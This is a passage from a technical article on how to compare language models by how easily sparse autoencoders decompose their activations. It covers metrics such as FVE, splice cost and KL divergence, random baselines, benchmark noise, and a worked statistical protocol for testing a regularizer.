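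The dictionary still shouldn't be able to match many individual features. If the starting directions are spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of the 73,728 latents could reach a similarity of only about 0.7 to a typical feature, below the 0.8 used in the synthetic test. Yet FVE falls by only six points, the same as the gap between models A and B in the example that introduced the frontier. Two subject models could therefore differ in FVE by this much even if their dictionaries recover the same number of features.

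Autoencoders with completely fixed directions do much worse, leaving 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the ordinary autoencoder. Reconstruction therefore depends on learning the directions, but not on learning them very accurately.

The other measures gave mixed results. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a concept, a BatchTopK dictionary whose directions were random and never trained matched the ordinary dictionary's accuracy of 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kind of test distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. Sparse probing may therefore be more sensitive to the information in a model's activations than to whether the dictionary has the right directions.

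### Training a model against the measure

These problems become more serious when the subject model's training rewards good autoencoder scores, because training can then change the model's activations to suit the measure. Gorton and Lewis's networks avoided this because their training loss didn't include an autoencoder. The loss for the Shakespeare models did include one, and the researchers who trained them noted the risk that a model might pack several features into one latent.

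For example, suppose a model represents two features, X and Y, along separate directions. Training could move both onto one direction and use the strength $a$ along it to distinguish them, with 0 for neither, 1 for X alone, 2 for Y alone and 3 for both. An autoencoder can then reconstruct every case perfectly with a single latent, whereas before it needed two when both features were active. FVE stays at 100% and L0 falls, but neither feature has its own direction any more.

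The model can still use the two features separately, because a later layer can recover them with two ReLU units:

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2), \qquad X = a-2Y$$

Merging therefore doesn't have to make the model's predictions worse. It moves some of the complexity out of the activations and into the layers that use them. Training a new autoencoder afterwards, as the Shakespeare experimenters did, wouldn't reveal the problem, because any other autoencoder could reconstruct the merged direction just as easily.

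Researchers could create a weaker version of the same pressure without adding anything to the loss, by trying many training methods and keeping the one with the best frontier. This would favour methods that happened to merge features or discard rare ones.

**Probing** can reveal merging if a linear classifier uses the full activations, not just the latents. In the example, if the four strengths are equally common, no single cut-off on $a$ identifies X correctly more than 75% of the time. Before merging, a linear classifier could have done so every time. A nonlinear classifier still could, which shows that the model has kept the information but no longer stores X along its own direction. If both classifiers did badly, the model would probably have discarded X. If the linear classifier did well on the full activations but no small group of latents did, the dictionary would more likely be at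 fault.

The main limitation is that probing requires labelled examples. It can't detect the merging of features that nobody thought to test.

Testing on models with **known features** avoids that limitation. A researcher could add the autoencoder loss to the training of a toy network like Gorton and Lewis's, where the weights show the direction assigned to each input feature. In their networks, the dot product of two features' weight vectors gives the interference between them, and merged features would have vectors pointing the same way. Models trained on board games would provide a more realistic test, and the state of the board would still supply the correct answers. Neither test would prove that a large language model behaves the same way, but if a loss caused merging even in a small network, that would be a strong reason to distrust the better curve.

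**Editing the model** tests whether features can change independently. RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, does this with facts such as the country and language of Paris. It transfers selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. If one latent carried both country and language, changing the country would tend to change the language too.

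When two models have different reconstruction errors, an edit can have different side effects in each simply because the reconstruction replaces the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* gives a form of edit that avoids this by keeping the error:

$$x' = x + D(z'-z)$$

Here $D$ contains the dictionary directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the latent values before and after the edit. Only the intended change reaches the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues leave the error out of their RAVEL test because including it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02. Anyone using RAVEL to compare models should check whether this choice affects the ranking.

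Editing scores also need a random baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports RAVEL scores on Gemma 2 2B of about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 160 or more, and 0.57 to 0.62 for those with fixed random decoders. Random decoders that could rotate slightly during training did as well as ordinary ones or better, reaching 0.78 at an L0 of 320. A good score therefore doesn't establish that each latent matches a feature, although a fall in the score after training a model against an autoencoder would still be a warning.

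**Other decomposition methods** help most when they examine something that the training loss didn't reward. A transcoder learns a sparse approximation of what a component such as an MLP does to its input, instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. In the example of X and Y, the next MLP has to do extra computation to separate the merged features, so a transcoder for that MLP might need as many latents as before, or more, even though the activations look simpler. Elimadi's search for circuits is a similar check, since it used the model's own connections and no autoencoder.

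A second sparse autoencoder of a different type would be a much weaker check. TopK and JumpReLU select latents differently, but both would represent the merged direction with one latent and reconstruct it perfectly.

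## How should a comparison be designed and measured?

Many comparisons report splice cost or a related measure of lost performance as well as FVE.

### Measuring lost performance

The usual procedure takes three runs of the subject model on the same text. The model runs intact, then with the reconstruction in place of the activation, then with a vector of zeros in its place, which is called zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this on 1,000 samples of 128 tokens that played no part in training the autoencoder. If the average cross-entropy losses of the three runs are $L$, $L_{\text{splice}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$, then

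$$\text{splice cost} = L_{\text{splice}} - L, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

Splice cost is in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes, 0% for an autoencoder that always returns zeros. Because loss recovered also depends on the ablated loss, the two measures can rank models differently, as in this invented example.

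| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact loss | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Spliced loss | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Ablated loss | 10.00 | 5.10 |
| Splice cost | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Loss recovered | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Inserting the reconstruction raises B's loss less than A's, but B has the lower loss-recovered score because zeroing the activation raises A's loss by 7 nats and B's by only 2. A training method could therefore raise loss recovered just by making the model more sensitive to ablation.

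This may affect the results for the self-ablating transformers described earlier. Ferrao and colleagues appear to have used loss recovered as their score. If so, the increase in loss from splicing in the dictionary's reconstruction was 37% of the increase from ablation for the baseline, and 28% for the best self-ablating model. The two models' increases from splicing would be equal if the increase from ablation were 32% larger for the self-ablating model than for the baseline.

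Loss recovered also makes poor reconstructions look good. Gao and colleagues point out that its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, is so damaging that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report the compute figure. Comparing two training methods this way requires knowing how loss falls with compute under each.

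A third measure, KL divergence, compares the model's predictions before and after the replacement. If the intact model gives the next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$ and the spliced model gives it $q(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Splice cost depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes in the rest of the prediction. Suppose the intact model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the splice cost is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. Averaged over a lot of text, the two measures would agree if the intact model's probabilities were exactly right.

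A low splice cost or KL divergence can also mean that later layers make little use of the activation. In the extreme case, a random network that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 whether it receives the activation, the reconstruction or zeros. Its splice cost is near zero however bad the reconstruction is, and loss recovered is a ratio of two numbers near zero. Heap and colleagues warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that loss recovered makes sense only for their trained models.

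### When splice cost and FVE disagree

Training can lower a model's splice cost without changing the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two much thinner trainable matrices. They inserted already trained Gemma Scope autoencoders into Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, then trained the added matrices to bring the spliced model's predictions close to the original model's. After 15 million tokens, the gap between the two models' losses had shrunk by 30% to 55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats.

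These experiments adapted only the layers after the autoencoder, because changes to earlier layers could have altered its L0. The autoencoder's input therefore stayed the same. A plot of FVE against L0 would show identical curves for the original and adapted models, even with newly trained autoencoders, while a plot of splice cost would show a large improvement.

Adapting only the layer immediately after the autoencoder gave 88% of the reduction in loss. That layer may have learned to correct the errors of one particular autoencoder. A new autoencoder would make different errors, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would carry over. This is another reason to train new autoencoders before comparing models, as in the Shakespeare experiments.

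Chen and colleagues measured the gap from the original model's loss, which suits their aim of imitating that model. A comparison of two models should measure how much splicing in the autoencoder raises each model's loss above its own intact loss. Suppose the original model's loss is 2.50 intact and 2.60 spliced, and adaptation lowers the spliced loss to 2.56. The gap from 2.50 then shrinks by 40%. But if the adapted model's own intact loss is 2.52, splicing raises its loss by 0.04, which is 60% less than the original increase. If its intact loss is 2.48, the reduction is only 20%. Intact performance may well have shifted in their experiment. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 2B model's score without the autoencoder rose from 49.3 to 50.0 after adaptation, and the 9B model's fell from 70.0 to 68.8.

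Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got a similar improvement by changing the autoencoder instead of the subject model. For the last 25 million tokens of training, the loss combined squared error with KL divergence. This reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20% to 50%, and adding other corrections, such as small adapters after the autoencoder, helped little further. Karvonen suggests that autoencoders trained only on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. That error could be larger in one subject model than in another. If the rise in cross-entropy differs between two models, a researcher could fine-tune both models' autoencoders the same way and check whether the difference remains.

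The same work found the opposite disagreement, where fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same cross-entropy as the combined loss but a much larger squared error. Many different activations can lead to the same predictions, so splicing an inaccurate reconstruction into the model can still give low cross-entropy.

A claim that training made activations easier to decompose should therefore be based on FVE, or on content FVU if there are outliers. Splice cost is better evidence that the model works well when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. If splice cost improves and FVE doesn't, the change is probably in the later layers.

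### Matching models on task performance

A model that has lost ability, like the self-ablating transformers, may have less to reconstruct. A fair comparison therefore has to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of a weaker model.

One possible control is an unregularized model with the same loss as the regularized one. Researchers often save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from partway through training, so the control can be an early checkpoint from the unregularized run. For example, if the regularizer raises the loss from 3.10 to 3.20, the control would be an unregularized checkpoint with a loss of 3.20.

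| Subject model | Task loss | FVE at an L0 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized, end of training | 3.10 | 0.80 |
| Unregularized, earlier checkpoint | 3.20 | 0.82 |
| Regularized, end of training | 3.20 | 0.86 |

The regularized model is 0.06 ahead of the finished control but only 0.04 ahead of the control checkpoint with the same loss, so stopping ordinary training early would have given a third of the apparent benefit.

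With several checkpoints and several regularizer strengths, a researcher can plot this as two curves, one for the control and one for the regularized models. Task loss goes on the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis shows either FVE at a fixed L0 or the L0 needed to reach a fixed FVE. If the regularized models fall on the control's curve, the regularizer offers no benefit over early stopping. If they lie above it on the FVE plot, or below it on the L0 plot, they are easier to reconstruct than ordinary models that predict equally well.

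An early checkpoint is an imperfect control because most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint from the middle hasn't been through that stage. It may also lack the outliers of a finished model. A shorter training run with a complete learning-rate schedule avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second, so its activations still need to be checked for outliers.

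Models with equal average loss can also differ in what they have learned. One might predict names well and dates badly, while another does the opposite. Comparing losses on each of several kinds of token, or scores on several tasks, would reveal large differences of this sort.

For some purposes, the spliced loss is the most useful number because it combines task loss and splice cost. In the example that opened this section, model B has the lower splice cost, but model A predicts better with its dictionary in place, with a loss of 3.20 compared with 3.25 for B. If both dictionaries use the same L0, an analyst who wants the best predictor built from readable parts should choose A.

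### Which runs to repeat

Two models trained in the same way from different random starts will have slightly different curves. Two autoencoders trained on the same model will also differ. If a researcher trains $n$ subject models with one method and fits $r$ autoencoders to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{SAE}}^2}{nr}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation between subject models and $\sigma_{\text{SAE}}$ is the standard deviation between autoencoders on one model. Training more autoencoders per model shrinks only the right-hand term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is 0.010 in FVE and $\sigma_{\text{SAE}}$ is 0.002. One subject model with ten autoencoders gives a standard error of 0.010, while five subject models with one autoencoder each give 0.0046, for half as many autoencoders.

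Comparing one regularized model with one control can show only that one is easier to reconstruct than the other, however many autoencoders are trained on them. The difference might come from chance variation between the two training runs. Attributing it to the regularizer requires several runs with the regularizer and several without. The Shakespeare experiment meets this requirement with ten pairs of models, but Elimadi's study and Gorton and Lewis's don't.

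*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much an autoencoder's random start matters by comparing four versions of the Matryoshka autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with three random starts for each. The four versions ranked in the same order by explained variance every time. The average rank correlation between starts was 0.87 for KL divergence and 0.73 for cross-entropy. A comparison based on FVE may therefore need fewer autoencoders per model than one based on splice cost. The study gives no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ because all the autoencoders shared one subject model.

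The sparsity–reconstruction curve can be stable across training runs even when the dictionary's latents are not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the latents one to one to maximize the similarity of their directions. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When nine autoencoders were compared on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap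 fell as $k$ increased and rose with longer training.

If a latent for some concept appears in the regularized model's dictionary but not in the control's, retraining the autoencoders from a different random initialization might reverse the result. Claims about particular latents therefore need several autoencoders per model, even if claims about the frontier don't.

Claims about latents also need more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. The language model's performance with the reconstruction in place was usually close to the reference at 25 million tokens. But for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Short training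 runs may be enough for a pilot study of the curves, but small gaps between models might still need the longer runs, because the paper scored performance relative to zero ablation, which compresses differences near the top of the scale.

### Noise in the other benchmarks

Researchers often use SAEBench scores to support a claim that one curve is better, but those scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$, two single scores must differ by more than about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The table gives this threshold for some of the measures.

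| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Averaging several evaluations lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$ with three evaluations of each autoencoder and $1.5s$ with five, although the paper reports $1.6s$ and $1.0s$. These thresholds come from one autoencoder on one model and don't include variation between training runs, so comparing training methods will require larger differences.

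More seriously, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fall at some settings as an autoencoder trains. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends using neither benchmark. These problems weaken two of Karvonen and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B before and after training, one favouring the trained model and the other the untrained one. Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable benchmark in the audit.

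### Putting an interval on the gap

The simplest design trains subject models in pairs, each with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, so that only the regularizer differs. For each pair, the researcher traces both curves, interpolates them to the same L0, and subtracts. If a model has several autoencoders at a given setting, their scores should be averaged first, because they don't count as separate tests of the regularizer. With $n$ pairs, the 95% interval for the average gap is

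$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the gaps, $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $t$ depends on $n$. Suppose five pairs have FVE gaps of 0.052, 0.031, 0.047, 0.018 and 0.042 at an L0 of 32. The mean is 0.038, the standard deviation is 0.014 and $t$ is 2.78, so the interval runs from 0.021 to 0.055. With three pairs, $t$ would be 4.30, so small studies pay a heavy price in precision.

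Repeating the calculation at each L0 gives a band around the gap. Points along one curve come from the same subject model, so measuring five pairs at four L0 values doesn't provide 20 independent results. Testing many L0 values also makes it more likely that one of them will show a gap by chance. Choosing in advance to test either one L0 or the average gap over a stated range avoids this. For the horizontal gap, a researcher can take the ratio of each pair's L0s at equal FVE, calculate the interval for the logarithm of the ratio, and convert its endpoints back to ratios.

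### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new regularizer makes the activations of a language model with 160 million parameters easier to decompose.

The researcher trains five pairs of models, each with one regularized model and one control without the regularizer. The controls reach a loss of 3.10 and the regularized models 3.15. To match this higher loss, the researcher also trains five controls for less time, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and these reach 3.15 too. The comparison therefore has 15 subject models.

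Before training any autoencoders, the researcher writes down the layer, the evaluation tokens, the main L0 and the formula for each score. The formula is needed because the same score name can refer to different formulas. For example, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" that measures activations from zero instead of from their mean, and leaves out tokens with massive activations. The paper states both choices clearly, but its figures aren't comparable with standard FVE.

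**Activation diagnostics.** For every model, the researcher measures the average activation norm, PC1's share of the variance, the ratio $\gamma$ that predicts dead latents, and the participation ratio outside PC1. In this example, the regularized models have 30% smaller activations and a lower participation ratio, and PC1 accounts for about 90% of the variance in all the models. The researcher therefore subtracts each model's mean activation, divides by a single number per model to equalize scale, and chooses content FVU as the main score. Because the regularized models have a lower participation ratio, compression alone could improve their curve.

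**Sweeps with two autoencoder types.** The researcher trains 120 autoencoders, one TopK and one JumpReLU at each L0 of about 20, 40, 80 and 160 on each of the 15 models. The researcher searches for a good learning rate separately for each group of models, with the same number of trials per group. Chanin took about three hours on one H100 to train an autoencoder on 300 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, the sweep would take about 360 hours on one H100, though a smaller subject model should take less time.

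The table gives the reduction in content FVU at the main L0 of 40, with 95% intervals.

| Regularized models compared with | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length controls | 0.050 (0.032 to 0.068) | 0.046 (0.026 to 0.066) |
| Shorter controls with equal loss | 0.031 (0.012 to 0.050) | 0.027 (0.006 to 0.048) |

The regularized models do better with both types, but their lead shrinks by about 40% when task loss is equal. Splicing raises their loss by 0.03 nats less than it does in the shorter controls, but the interval runs from 0.07 less to 0.01 more, so the direction of the difference is uncertain.

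**Baselines.** The researcher trains TopK autoencoders at the main L0 on Gaussian data with the same covariance as each model's activations. For the shorter controls, the fraction of variance outside PC1 left unexplained is 0.240 on real activations and 0.560 on Gaussian data, a ratio of 0.43. For the regularized models, the fractions are 0.209 and 0.488, also a ratio of 0.43. Lower effective dimension could therefore account for the regularized models' whole improvement.

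The researcher can report that, for this architecture and training data, the regularizer reduced content FVU by about 0.03 compared with ordinary models of equal loss, measured at one layer and an L0 of 40. The report should add that Gaussian data showed a proportional improvement, so there is no evidence that the regularizer created sparser features. The data also don't show that it reduced superposition, made individual latents more meaningful or would help a larger model.
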